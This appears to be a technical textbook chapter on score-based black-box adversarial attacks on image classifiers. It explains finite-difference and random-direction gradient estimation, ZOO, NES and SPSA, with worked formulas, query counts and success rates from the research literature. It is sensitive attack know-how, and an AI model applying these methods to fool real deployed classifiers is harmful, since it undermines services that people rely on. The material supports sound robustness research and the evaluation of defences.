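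### Why a smaller interval is not always better

Both errors shrink with h, so an attacker with exact scores could make h as small as they liked. But a service may round its scores, and even unrounded scores contain small errors from computer arithmetic. If each measured loss can be wrong by up to e, the difference between two of them can be wrong by up to 2e, and dividing by a small h magnifies that error.

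Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give bounds that combine the two effects. The Euclidean distance between the estimated gradient and the true one is at most

$$\sqrt{n}\left(\frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2e}{h}\right) \ \text{for forward differences}, \qquad \sqrt{n}\left(\frac{Mh^2}{6} + \frac{e}{h}\right) \ \text{for central ones}.$$

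Here n is the number of coordinates, which equals the dimension d. L is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, not the loss. Between two points a distance r apart, the gradient changes by at most Lr. M is the corresponding limit for the matrix of second derivatives. In each bracket, the truncation error grows with h, while the measurement error grows as h shrinks. The factor √n appears because n coordinate errors of equal size have a combined Euclidean length of √n times one of them.

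The best interval is where the sum in the bracket stops falling and starts to rise. Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives L/2 = 2e/h² for forward differences and Mh/3 = e/h² for central ones, so that

$$h_{\text{forward}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{e}{L}}, \qquad h_{\text{central}} = \sqrt[3]{\frac{3e}{M}}.$$

(A summary table in the same paper has 6e/M under the cube root, which makes the two terms equal instead of minimising their sum and gives a bound about 6% larger.) At the best interval, the forward error bound is proportional to the square root of e and the central error bound to e to the power 2/3. Making the scores a hundred times more precise makes the forward bound 10 times smaller and the central bound about 22 times smaller.

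Suppose now that the three-input classifier reports its probabilities to two decimals. The table gives central differences for each input.

| Scores and interval | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.463 | 0.231 | −0.116 |
| Exact scores, h = 0.01 | −0.463 | 0.231 | −0.116 |
| Rounded scores, h = 0.01 | −0.654 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded scores, h = 0.2 | −0.462 | 0.229 | −0.130 |

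With h = 0.01, moving the first input up and down gives probabilities of 0.772 and 0.765 for class A. The classifier rounds these to 0.77 and 0.76, which exaggerates the difference, and the estimated rate is about −0.65. For the third input, the probabilities are 0.769 and 0.768. Both round to 0.77, so the estimated rate is zero. A sign step of 0.35 based on these estimates would move only the first input, and the logit would fall from 1.2 to 0.5, leaving the classifier's answer as A. With h = 0.2, all three signs are right, so a step of the same size produces the wrong answer, as it does with the true gradient.

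The formulas lead to the same conclusion. Rounding to two decimals can shift the probability by 0.005, which shifts this loss by about 0.007. For this classifier, L is 1.31 and M is 1.16, so the best interval for central differences is 0.26. The error is then at most 0.07, while the gradient has length 0.53. For forward differences, the best interval is 0.15 and the error is at most 0.33. For a central difference with h = 0.01, the error bound is 1.2, more than twice the length of the gradient, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the direction of the estimate.

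A sign step tolerates a good deal of error because it uses only the sign of each rate, which is correct whenever the error is smaller than the rate. Measurement error therefore first produces wrong signs in the coordinates with the smallest rates, which contribute least to the change in the loss.

An attacker rarely knows L or M. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, proposed a search for h that needs only e. For measured losses f it computes the ratio

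$$\frac{|f(t+4h) - 4f(t+h) + 3f(t)|}{8e}.$$

The combination in the numerator cancels the value and the slope of the loss, leaving its curvature plus noise. Noise alone can contribute at most 1 to the ratio. The interval h is too small if the ratio is below 1.5 and too large if it is above 6. The search multiplies or divides h by four until it passes the right size, then narrows the range. For forward differences on the first input of the rounded classifier, it starts at h = 0.097 and finds a ratio of 0.35. It would next try 0.39, which means evaluating the classifier with the first input at 2.15, above the maximum pixel value of 1. The search also requires extra queries. The attacks on image classifiers described below use one fixed interval for all pixels.

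The image format also limits how small the interval h can be. If a service accepts only 8-bit files, whose smallest step is 1/255, an attacker who uses h = 0.0001 sends the same image each time and measures a rate of zero. If the scores are precise, this limit adds little error. For M near 1, a central difference at h = 1/255 has a truncation error of about 0.000003 per coordinate.

The bounds assume that the gradient changes smoothly. In a piecewise linear network, the gradient jumps at the boundaries between pieces, so strictly speaking no finite L exists. Within one piece, the finite difference of a logit has no truncation error. Across several pieces, it gives the average slope between the two points, which may be more useful than the slope at a single point to an attacker planning a large step.

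In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues encountered both kinds of error when they attacked networks that read handwritten digits. With unrounded scores, intervals from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked about equally well. Smaller intervals were less successful because they changed the scores too little to measure. When the researchers rounded the probabilities to two decimals, an interval of 0.01 produced no adversarial examples, and an interval of 1.0, the whole range of a pixel, succeeded on 7% of images.

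### The price of a full gradient

For a colour image 299 pixels on a side, estimating the gradient at one point takes 536,406 queries with central differences, about twice the 268,204 that forward differences need. For a colour image 200 pixels on a side, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives 120,001 queries for forward differences and 240,000 for central differences. Chen and colleagues note that one evaluation of a network as large as Inception v3 can take tens of milliseconds. At ten milliseconds each, 536,406 sequential evaluations take about an hour and a half, and a hundred gradient steps take about six days.

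An attack can use fewer queries by leaving most pixels unmeasured. A year before ZOO, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) did this with a greedy local search in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. Their attack first tries a random tenth of the pixels, strongly changing one at a time and recording the probability of the true class. It then alters the five pixels whose trials lowered that probability most, and in the next round tries only the pixels in small squares around those five. The search stops when the label changes or after 150 rounds.

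Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call this an implicit approximation to the gradient. It resembles a finite difference with a very large interval, used to rank pixels rather than to measure a rate. The ranking partly reflects the gradient, since 23% of the pixels that the search chose were in the top tenth by true gradient, compared with the 10% expected by chance. On four ImageNet networks, the attack changed about half a percent of the pixels. It raised one network's error rate from 58.3% to 93.6%, so the network misclassified about 85% of the images it had previously classified correctly. On a deeper, 19-layer network, the error rate rose from 46.4% to 72.1%, which corresponds to about 48% of the correctly classified images. Bhagoji and colleagues put the number of queries at 500 per round and 75,000 per image, close to the most the search can use.

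### ZOO: a few coordinates at a time

Chen and colleagues wanted the small changes that Carlini and Wagner's attack finds, but without access to the network. ZOO keeps that attack's objective, the squared size of the change plus c times a loss, but computes the loss from the logarithms of the probabilities F, because a black-box attacker can't see the logits. For a target class t, the loss is

$$f(x) = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} \log F(x)_i - \log F(x)_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

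For a softmax classifier this is the same loss, because the differences between log probabilities equal the differences between logits. Taking logarithms matters in practice because the raw probabilities of a confident network hardly change when a pixel changes.

The attack uses stochastic coordinate descent to avoid computing a full gradient before each update. It picks coordinates at random, estimates the rate of change along each with a central difference, and moves only those coordinates. To use a graphics processor efficiently, ZOO handles 128 coordinates at once, so one iteration takes 256 queries. The difference interval is 0.0001 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. That is about a fortieth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so this form of the attack needs a target that accepts much more precise pixel values.

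To decide how far to move a coordinate, ZOO uses Adam, an optimizer common in the training of neural networks. For each coordinate it keeps a running average m of the estimated rates and a running average v of their squares, corrects both for having started at zero, and changes the coordinate by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where η is the step size. (The full formula adds a tiny number to avoid division by zero.) On the first visit to a coordinate, m is the estimated rate and v is its square, so the coordinate moves by exactly η against the sign of the estimate. On later visits it moves by about η if the estimates agree and by less if they conflict. Multiplying all the estimates by a constant would leave the moves unchanged. This supports an argument that Chen and colleagues make for tolerating imprecise estimates, which is that the fast gradient sign method succeeds with nothing more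 than signs.

Central differences also offer a second derivative almost for nothing:

$$\varphi''(t) \approx \frac{\varphi(t+h) - 2\varphi(t) + \varphi(t-h)}{h^2}.$$

The attacker already has the two outer values, and one query at the current image supplies the middle value for every coordinate in the batch. With the second derivative, ZOO can use Newton's method, which divides the first derivative by the second to estimate how far away the minimum is. If the estimated second derivative is zero or negative, the attack takes an ordinary gradient step instead.

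Estimating the second derivative takes almost no extra queries, but measurement error can shift the estimate by as much as 4e/h². On the first input of the three-input classifier, with h = 0.01, the formula correctly gives 0.71 from exact scores but gives 131 when the probabilities are rounded to two decimals. At ZOO's interval of 0.0001, the errors of 32-bit arithmetic, about one part in ten million, could shift the second-derivative estimate by 40 but the first-derivative estimate by only about 0.001. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that Adam usually worked better than Newton's method.

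Precision also caused trouble with Carlini and Wagner's substitution of ½(tanh w + 1) for each pixel. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or white, and a small change in w hardly changes such a pixel, so the estimated rates of change vanished. For digits, Chen and colleagues therefore searched over the pixels directly and clipped them to the valid range after each update.

On large photographs, updating 128 coordinates at a time is still slow, so ZOO also shrinks the space it searches. It optimises a small noise image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, uses interpolation to enlarge it to 299 by 299, and adds it to the photograph. Each of the small image's 3,072 coordinates controls a patch of roughly nine by nine pixels in one colour. Visiting every coordinate once now takes 6,144 queries instead of 536,406. There may be no adversarial example among such coarse patterns,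 so for hard cases the attack increases the noise image's resolution during the search, from 32 pixels on a side to 64 and then 128.

In these larger spaces, ZOO switches from sampling coordinates uniformly to what Chen and colleagues call importance sampling. It divides the noise image into regions, measures how much the pixels in each have changed so far, and samples more often where the changes are large. These regions tend to lie on the main object, while the corners and edges of the photograph usually matter less.

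### What ZOO achieved and how many queries it took

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and with attacks on a substitute model. They ran untargeted attacks on 200 images from each dataset. For the targeted attacks, they took 100 images from each dataset, skipped those that the target model misclassified, and tried all nine wrong labels for each of the rest. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the average Euclidean size of the change to the image.

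| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 100% (1.48) | 100% (2.01) | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.38) |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% (1.50) | 98.9% (1.99) | 100% (0.20) | 96.8% (0.40) |
| ZOO with Newton's method | 100% (1.52) | 98.9% (2.06) | 100% (0.24) | 97.0% (0.54) |
| Carlini and Wagner, on a substitute | 33.3% (3.61) | 26.7% (5.27) | 25.3% (2.97) | 5.3% (5.74) |
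| One sign step on a substitute | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

With enough queries, an attacker who sees only scores can do nearly as well as one who has the model, both in how often the attack succeeds and in how small the change is. The comparison with substitutes is less even, because ZOO read every class score while the substitute needed only labels, and ZOO can take far more queries. Chen and colleagues trained each substitute from 150 images with five rounds of augmentation. By Papernot and colleagues' formula, this takes 4,800 queries, made once for any number of attacks. One run of ZOO on a single digit image can take 768,000 queries over 3,000 iterations. The attack repeats the run up to nine times to find the best c, although it stops a run early if the loss no longer falls.

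Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 150 ImageNet photographs. They left out the substitute-model attack, arguing that a substitute of comparable capacity would need a tremendous amount of training data. They allowed 1,500 iterations in the 3,072-coordinate space and fixed c because searching for it would have taken too much computation. As they point out, this means estimating only 192,000 derivatives, 128 per iteration, which is fewer than the number of coordinates in the photograph. Each derivative takes two queries, so the limit per image is 384,000 queries, still fewer than one full central-difference gradient would need.

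Within that limit, untargeted black-box attacks succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, against 100% for the white-box attack. Their changes had an average Euclidean length of 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37. Spread over so many coordinates, even the larger change has a root-mean-square of only about 0.6 of a brightness step, so saving the result as an 8-bit image could round much of it away.

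Chen and colleagues tried a targeted attack on only one photograph, which they chose because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Inception v3 labelled it "bagel" with 97.0% confidence, and they tried to change the label to "grand piano", which began with a probability of 0.0006%. With every technique in use, the attack first reached the target label at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling, it took about 4.5 million. Without gradually enlarging the noise image, it had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations. With κ = 0, "grand piano" came first by a slight margin, with a probability of a little over 0.6%.

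Tu, Ting and colleagues, several of whom helped develop ZOO, later measured in *AutoZOOM* (2018) how many queries ZOO needed before its first success in targeted attacks, using a reduced search space for all three datasets. After that first success, ZOO spends its remaining queries making the change to the image smaller. The average was between 13,000 and 36,000 queries on MNIST and between 10,000 and 26,000 on CIFAR-10, depending on how heavily the attack weighted the loss at the start. On ImageNet the average was 2.23 million, and ZOO succeeded for 76% of the images. Tu and colleagues concluded that estimating coordinates one by one inevitably takes too many queries, and warned that attacks that need so many queries can make a model look more robust than it is.

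### Sign steps and groups of pixels

Bhagoji and colleagues, working independently of Chen and colleagues, used finite differences for an easier problem. They fixed an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the change to the input instead of searching for the smallest change, then estimated the gradient and took either one sign step or several projected ones. Like Chen and colleagues, they took logarithms of the reported probabilities to recover differences between logits. An untargeted attack needs the probabilities of only two classes, the true class and the most probable other class.

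The choice of loss mattered even more than it did in white-box attacks. On digits, a single sign step using estimated gradients of the logit difference fooled the network on 92.9% of images, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 86.0% and 49.1%. Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the cross-entropy gradient from changes in the probability of the true class, which barely changes when the network is confident. They found that this loss worked best with an interval of 1.0, compared with 0.01 for the logit difference.

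A sign step from a full central difference takes 1,568 queries on MNIST and 6,144 on CIFAR-10. The stronger attack takes 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, which brings the total to 62,720 and 61,440 queries. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced this by measuring many coordinates together. In random grouping, the attacker divides the coordinates at random into groups of k and moves all the coordinates in a group by h at once. If v is the vector with a 1 for each member of the group and a 0 elsewhere, then

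$$\frac{f(x + hv) - f(x - hv)}{2hk}$$

estimates the average rate in the group, and the attacker uses it for every member. The number of queries falls by a factor of k.

A group's average can have the wrong sign for some of its members. In the three-input classifier, grouping the first two inputs averages −0.463 and 0.231 to −0.116, so the attacker moves the second input the wrong way. A step of 0.35 then lowers the logit only to 0.675, and the classifier still outputs A. An attack with many steps can recover from such errors because it draws new groups at each step, so a coordinate given the wrong sign at one step may get the right sign at the next.

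The other method uses principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a collection of images varies most. The attacker measures how fast the loss changes along each of the leading patterns, then adds the patterns together, each weighted by its rate. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to vary together, so a few hundred patterns can capture most of the variation. The attacker can tell whether they also capture most of the gradient only by seeing whether the attack succeeds. Unlike random grouping, this method requires a collection of images that resembles the training data.

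The table below compares the methods on one network for each dataset. The perturbation limit is 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 brightness steps for CIFAR-10. Random grouping used groups of eight, and the principal-component method used 100 components for MNIST and 400 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Queries per image (MNIST; CIFAR-10) | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
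|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every coordinate | 1,568; 6,144 | 92.9% | 29.9% | 86.0% | 23.0% |
| One step, random groups | 196; 768 | 61.5% | 15.9% | 66.8% | 19.0% |
| One step, principal components | 200; 800 | 88.1% | 23.2% | 66.9% | 21.0% |
| Many steps, every coordinate | 62,720; 61,440 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Many steps, random groups | about 8,000; 7,680 | 98.4% | 73.8% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
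| Many steps, principal components | about 8,000 for both | – | 96.2% | – | 81.0% |

When Bhagoji and colleagues measured every coordinate, the attack matched its white-box counterpart almost exactly. On MNIST, targeted attacks using true gradients succeeded 30.1% of the time with one step and 99.6% with many. When queries are limited, several rough gradients can work better than one accurate gradient. On CIFAR-10, 7,680 queries are enough for little more than one accurate gradient or ten rough ones. The accurate gradient succeeded on 23% of targeted attacks and the ten rough ones on 97%.

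Of the two ways of saving queries, principal components did much better for targeted attacks on MNIST, while random groups did better on CIFAR-10. The variation in digits may be easier to summarise in 100 patterns because large areas of their background never change.

Grouping also helps when the target rounds its scores, because moving many pixels at once changes the scores more. With probabilities rounded to two decimals on MNIST, a one-step attack using cross-entropy and an interval of 1.0 succeeded on 11% of images. Groups of 100 pixels raised this to 19%, and repeated steps to 28%.

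Bhagoji and colleagues compared their 8,000 queries with about 1.5 million for ZOO on MNIST, a factor of 192. Their supplementary material gives 770,000 for ZOO, which matches 3,000 iterations of 256 queries and would halve the factor. Counting only the queries up to the first success, as Tu and colleagues did, would reduce it much further. The two attacks also solve different problems. In untargeted attacks, ZOO changed digits by an average Euclidean distance of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for random grouping. Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked stronger CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies above 92%, compared with about 80% for ZOO's target.

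They ran the same attacks on networks trained with adversarial examples, and again the estimated gradients did about as well as the true ones. Against a digit network trained on examples made with a single sign step, the many-step attack succeeded on 76.5% of images with estimated gradients and 78.5% with true ones. Against one trained on examples from many-step attacks, the figures were 11.6% and 11.0%. A single step using estimated gradients fooled the first network on only 2.8% of images, because of gradient masking. A finite difference with a small interval measures the same local slope that backpropagation computes, so a slope that misleads a white-box attacker also misleads a black-box one. Adding a small random change to the image before estimating the gradient raised the single-step success rate to 32.2%.

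## Estimating the gradient from random directions (2018)

Measuring one coordinate at a time gives an attacker one entry of the gradient per pair of queries, while moving all the coordinates at once in a random direction gives a little information about every entry. The score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues uses random directions, and so needs a median of 11,550 queries per image, less than a twentieth of what one full finite-difference gradient takes.

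### The slope along a direction

Let f be the loss, g its gradient at the image x, and u a direction, which is a list of d numbers for how far each coordinate moves. The directional derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the image moves along u. It is the sum, over all coordinates, of each coordinate's rate times its movement, and a central difference along u estimates it with two queries:

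$$g \cdot u = \sum_i g_i u_i \approx \frac{f(x+hu) - f(x-hu)}{2h}.$$

This is one number, and the attacker wants d of them. Multiplying u by the measured slope gives a list of d numbers, and averaging these lists over k random directions gives the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{f(x+hu_j) - f(x-hu_j)}{2h}\,u_j.$$

For the three-input classifier, the gradient is (−0.463, 0.231, −0.116). The table lists four of the eight directions that move each input up or down by the same amount. The other four are the opposites of these and give the same products.

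| Direction u | Slope along u | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −0.347 | (−0.347, −0.347, −0.347) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −0.116 | (−0.116, −0.116, 0.116) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −0.810 | (−0.810, 0.810, −0.810) |
| (1, −1, −1) | −0.579 | (−0.579, 0.579, 0.579) |
| Average | | (−0.463, 0.231, −0.116) |

The average is exactly the gradient. Entry i of each product shows why:

$$(g \cdot u)\,u_i = g_i u_i^2 + \sum_{l \ne i} g_l u_l u_i.$$

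Here $u_i^2$ is always 1, while $u_l u_i$ is 1 as often as it is −1, so the sum over the other coordinates averages to zero. With only a few directions the sum does not fully cancel, and the remainder is the main error in the estimate. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014) use the same argument in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* for any distribution of directions in which the squares average 1 and the cross products average zero.

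Even one direction u gives a useful estimate, (g · u)u. Its inner product with the gradient g is (g · u)², which cannot be negative, so a short move along the estimate almost never changes the loss in the wrong direction. Individual signs can still be wrong, as with random grouping. For example, the direction (1, 1, 1) gives the wrong sign for the second input.

### The gradient of a smoothed loss

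That argument treats the loss as a straight line over the distance h. For Gaussian directions, whose entries are independent draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, there is an exact result for any h. Define the smoothed loss as the average of f over a Gaussian cloud of images around x:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+hu)\big].$$

Written as an integral over the points y = x + hu, this is f(y) times the density of the cloud. Only the density depends on x, and its derivative with respect to x is the density times (y − x)/h², which is u/h. Therefore

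$$\nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+hu)\,u\big].$$

Since −u is as likely as u, replacing f(x + hu) with f(x − hu) only changes the sign of this expectation. Half the difference between the two versions gives

$$\nabla F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+hu)-f(x-hu)}{2h}\,u\right],$$

which is the expected value of the estimate. The loss does not even have to be differentiable. At a kink where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, the smoothed loss has slope 0.5. For a piecewise linear network, the attacker therefore estimates an average over the pieces near the image.

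The smoothed gradient differs from the true one. Berahas and colleagues bound the difference by √d(Lh + e/h), where L limits how fast the gradient changes and e is the largest error in a measured loss. The first term grows with h and the second shrinks, so h can be too large or too small, as with coordinate-wise differences.

The formula without pairs has the same expectation, but it is nearly useless when h is small. The three-input classifier has a loss of 0.263, so with h = 0.001 each unpaired sample multiplies its direction by about 263, while the gradient has length 0.53. These large terms average out only over an enormous number of samples. Subtracting the loss at the opposite point cancels them within each pair.

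### SPSA and natural evolution strategies

James Spall introduced the version with random signs, known as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). In *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation* (1997), Spall says its main attraction is that it needs two measurements of the loss regardless of the number of parameters. Spall's *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* lists feedback control and image processing among its uses. Nesterov and Spokoiny later analysed Gaussian directions in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2017).

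Natural evolution strategies, or NES, also lead to the Gaussian formula. The method moves the centre of a cloud of random inputs to raise or lower the average loss over the cloud, rather than improving a single input. That average is the smoothed loss F. Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to adversarial attacks, keeping the width of the cloud fixed and pairing each Gaussian sample with its opposite.

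The two estimators are similar, but they move the coordinates by different amounts. SPSA moves every coordinate by exactly h, with a random sign, while NES moves about a third of them by more than h. In an image with 268,203 coordinates, NES moves about 700 by more than 3h. SPSA's expected estimate for a coordinate is its ordinary central difference, averaged over random shifts of ±h in all the other coordinates.

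### How accurate the estimate is

What matters most to an attacker is the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. For Gaussian directions and a loss that is linear over the distance h, Berahas and colleagues calculate an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{k}\,\|g\|^2.$$

(For random signs, d − 1 replaces d + 1.) The errors average to zero, so the expected squared length of the estimate is the squared length of the gradient plus this error, or ‖g‖²(k + d + 1)/k. The expected inner product of the estimate with the gradient is ‖g‖². The squared cosine of the angle is the squared inner product divided by the two squared lengths. Putting in the expected values gives

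$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{\|g\|^4}{\|g\|^2 \cdot \|g\|^2\,(k+d+1)/k} = \frac{k}{k+d+1}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate points exactly along the gradient, and 0 means that it is at right angles to it.

| Directions (queries) | Cosine, d = 3,072 | Cosine, d = 268,203 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 25 (50) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 (200) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 5,775 (11,550) | 0.81 | 0.15 |
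| 268,203 (536,406) | 0.99 | 0.71 |

When k is much smaller than d, quadrupling the number of directions doubles the cosine. The last row is a poor choice for the larger image, because central differences along the coordinates use the same 536,406 queries and give a cosine of almost 1. Random directions do worse because they overlap slightly, unlike coordinate directions, and so repeat some measurements. If the k random directions are chosen at right angles to one another, the squared cosine averages k/d. This makes almost no difference with 25 directions, but with d directions it raises the cosine from 0.71 to 1.

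Moving every pixel by about h also typically changes the loss √d times as much as moving one typical pixel by h, or 518 times as much for the larger image. The larger change is easier to detect when the target rounds its scores, which is also why moving pixels in groups helped Bhagoji and colleagues. However, the image moves √d times as far, and the loss may curve over that distance.

### A targeted attack with 11,550 queries

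Ilyas and colleagues used the estimate in place of the true gradient in projected gradient descent. They attacked Inception v3, which labels 78% of test photographs correctly. For each image, they chose a target class at random. Each gradient estimate used 50 queries, one for each of 25 Gaussian directions and their opposites, with h = 0.001. The attack then moved each pixel by 0.01 according to the sign of its estimated rate. It also used momentum, which carries part of the earlier estimates into the new one.

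The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, and the median number of queries corresponds to about 231 steps. The formula implies that each new estimate had a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient, or an angle of about 89.4 degrees.

Ilyas and colleagues describe their method as two to three orders of magnitude more query-efficient than earlier gradient estimation. They did not compare it directly with ZOO, because ZOO minimises the Euclidean size of the change and works with a fixed budget. Tu and colleagues found that ZOO needed an average of 2.23 million queries before its first targeted success on ImageNet, which would make the factor about 190. However, this compares an average with a median, which is not affected by how long the slowest attacks take. Part of the saving also comes from allowing larger changes. Ilyas and colleagues' limit of 0.05 per pixel allows a Euclidean change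 of up to 26, while ZOO's untargeted changes on the same network averaged 1.20.

### Why a poor estimate is enough

Berahas and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ask how many directions it takes for the error to be less than a fraction θ of the gradient's length, a condition under which standard descent methods provably make progress. For a linear loss, they prove that achieving this with probability above 1 − δ requires more than

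$$\frac{(1-2\sqrt{\delta})(d+1)}{\theta^2}$$

random directions, if δ is below one quarter and d is at least 15. With θ = 1/2, δ = 0.01 and d = 268,203, that is about 858,000 directions. Each takes at least one query, so the total is more than three times what forward differences along the coordinates need.

In simulations with 32 coordinates, the error from a single direction was never below the length of the gradient, and with 128 directions it was below half that length only about half the time. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions have no theoretical or practical advantage, at least in standard optimisation methods. In *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019), Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues had already found that directions at right angles to each other give much better estimates from the same number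 of samples.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate a gradient an attack needs. They computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates, gave every other coordinate a random sign, and took a single step of 0.05. More than 60% of the images were then misclassified. That figure may include some images that the classifier already got wrong, but it still shows that most of the signs can be chosen at random.

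The two findings concern different tasks. An error below half the gradient's length puts the estimate within 30 degrees of the gradient. A method that must settle close to a minimum needs roughly this accuracy, because the slope there is small and errors dominate. An attacker only has to cross a decision boundary, which is usually close to a high-dimensional image.

The weighted sum of pixels that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples also shows how inaccurate an attacker's gradient estimate can be. With 268,203 pixels and weights of average magnitude 0.01, a step of 0.05 with every sign correct raises the score by 134. If the attacker knows 20% of the signs and guesses the rest at random, about 60% are correct. The expected rise is then a fifth of 134, or 27, give or take a few tenths from the random signs. Even a rise of 4, about 3% of the full effect, would multiply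 the probability of one class relative to another by more than 50. Deep networks are close enough to weighted sums that an attack can succeed despite large errors in the gradient.

Random directions are better than a few accurately measured coordinates because the attack limits the change to each pixel. Under a Euclidean limit, neither method has an advantage on average, since the squared cosine also averages k/d with k random coordinates. An attacker who has measured 25 coordinates knows which way to move only 25 pixels, and obtains about 0.01% of the effect of a full sign step. One who has measured 25 random directions has an estimate for every pixel and can move them all by the full amount. Only about 50.4% of these moves are in the right direction, but together they obtain nearly 1% of the full effect, roughly a hundred times as much as moving the 25 pixels.

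The attacker can then repeat this many times. The median attack by Ilyas and colleagues measured 5,775 directions in all, which at a single point would have given an estimate with a cosine of 0.15 to the true gradient. In practice the gradient changes from step to step, and some steps undo earlier ones, but spreading the queries over many steps lets the attacker follow the gradient as it changes.

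*Prior Convictions* also shows that an attacker who assumes nothing about the gradient can improve little on this estimator. Each central difference gives the inner product of the unknown gradient with a known direction, which is one linear equation in d unknowns. Least squares picks the shortest gradient that satisfies all the equations. When k is much smaller than d, NES gives nearly the same answer, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that least squares is optimal in this setting.

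### Lower bounds on the number of queries

Duchi and colleagues prove how many more steps a method can need without gradients in convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and a search can't get stuck in a separate valley. At each step, the method receives either a noisy gradient or two function values that share the same noise. To get within η of the lowest possible loss, it needs on the order of 1/η² steps with gradients and d/η² steps with pairs of values. No method that uses pairs of values can reduce the factor d by more than a constant factor, and random directions are enough to achieve d/η². Using m values per step reduces the number of steps by a factor of up to about m, but leaves the total number of values the same.

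The proof uses a linear loss with d coefficients whose signs are unknown to the method. The method has to get most of these signs right to bring the loss near its minimum. Each noisy pair of values gives only limited information about the signs, so the method needs a number of pairs proportional to d.

Duchi and colleagues point out that the comparison depends on how much computation a gradient takes. If each of its entries takes as much as one function value, having the gradient saves nothing. Backpropagation takes only as much computation as a few runs of the model, so in the worst case access to the parameters reduces the computation by a factor of order d.

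Their analysis also covers losses with kinks, where an ordinary pair of measurements can give very large estimates. To avoid this, the method shifts the starting point slightly at random before measuring along a second random direction, which makes the pair unlikely to straddle a kink. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of steps by only a factor of order log d.

Ilyas and colleagues used 11,550 queries, far fewer than d, but this does not contradict the lower bound, for several reasons. The network's loss is not convex, and an attacker needs only a wrong label, not the lowest possible loss. The bound also depends on noise, because with exact scores d + 1 queries determine a linear loss completely. Finally, the bound concerns the hardest problem in a class, and real classifiers may be much easier to attack.

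Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derive a bound for attacks on classifiers themselves. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training examples. After q queries that return only labels, it must commit to a small change for every input. The attack succeeds if these changes fool the classifier on at least half as many inputs as a fully informed attacker could.

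With two classes, q answers can come out in at most $2^q$ ways, so the attacker has at most $2^q$ plans to choose from. Let p be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers against which any one plan succeeds. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the plans together must cover that share of the classifiers, so $2^q p \ge 1-\kappa$, or

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{p}.$$

The more the decision boundary varies with the training examples, the smaller p is. Głuch and Urbanke call this the entropy of the boundary. The logarithm keeps the bound low. If κ is 0.01 and no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the bound is 20 queries.

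Głuch and Urbanke also derive lower bounds on the number of queries for two artificial tasks. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on points from two parallel line segments, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples. A straight line fitted to the same data would need only a constant number, because two binary searches find two points on it. For a simplified model of a small network that separates two concentric spheres, the bound grows with d. They expect about d² queries to suffice, since the boundary is an ellipsoid with about d² parameters.

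Nobody has calculated this entropy for a large photograph classifier. It may be low, because most of Liu and colleagues' untargeted examples transferred to a second network without any queries. If one plan fools most trained networks on most attackable inputs, p is close to 1 and the bound is close to zero. The bound doesn't apply to attackers who see scores, since a score can take far more than two values, or to attackers who want to alter only one image.

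### Image size and the cost per step

Spall's method needs only two measurements per direction, whatever the size of the image, and descriptions of these attacks often present this as their main advantage. But Berahas and colleagues, discussing Nesterov and Spokoiny's method, note that with one random direction per step, the steps must be about d times smaller, so the method needs about d times as many steps as it would with accurate gradients.

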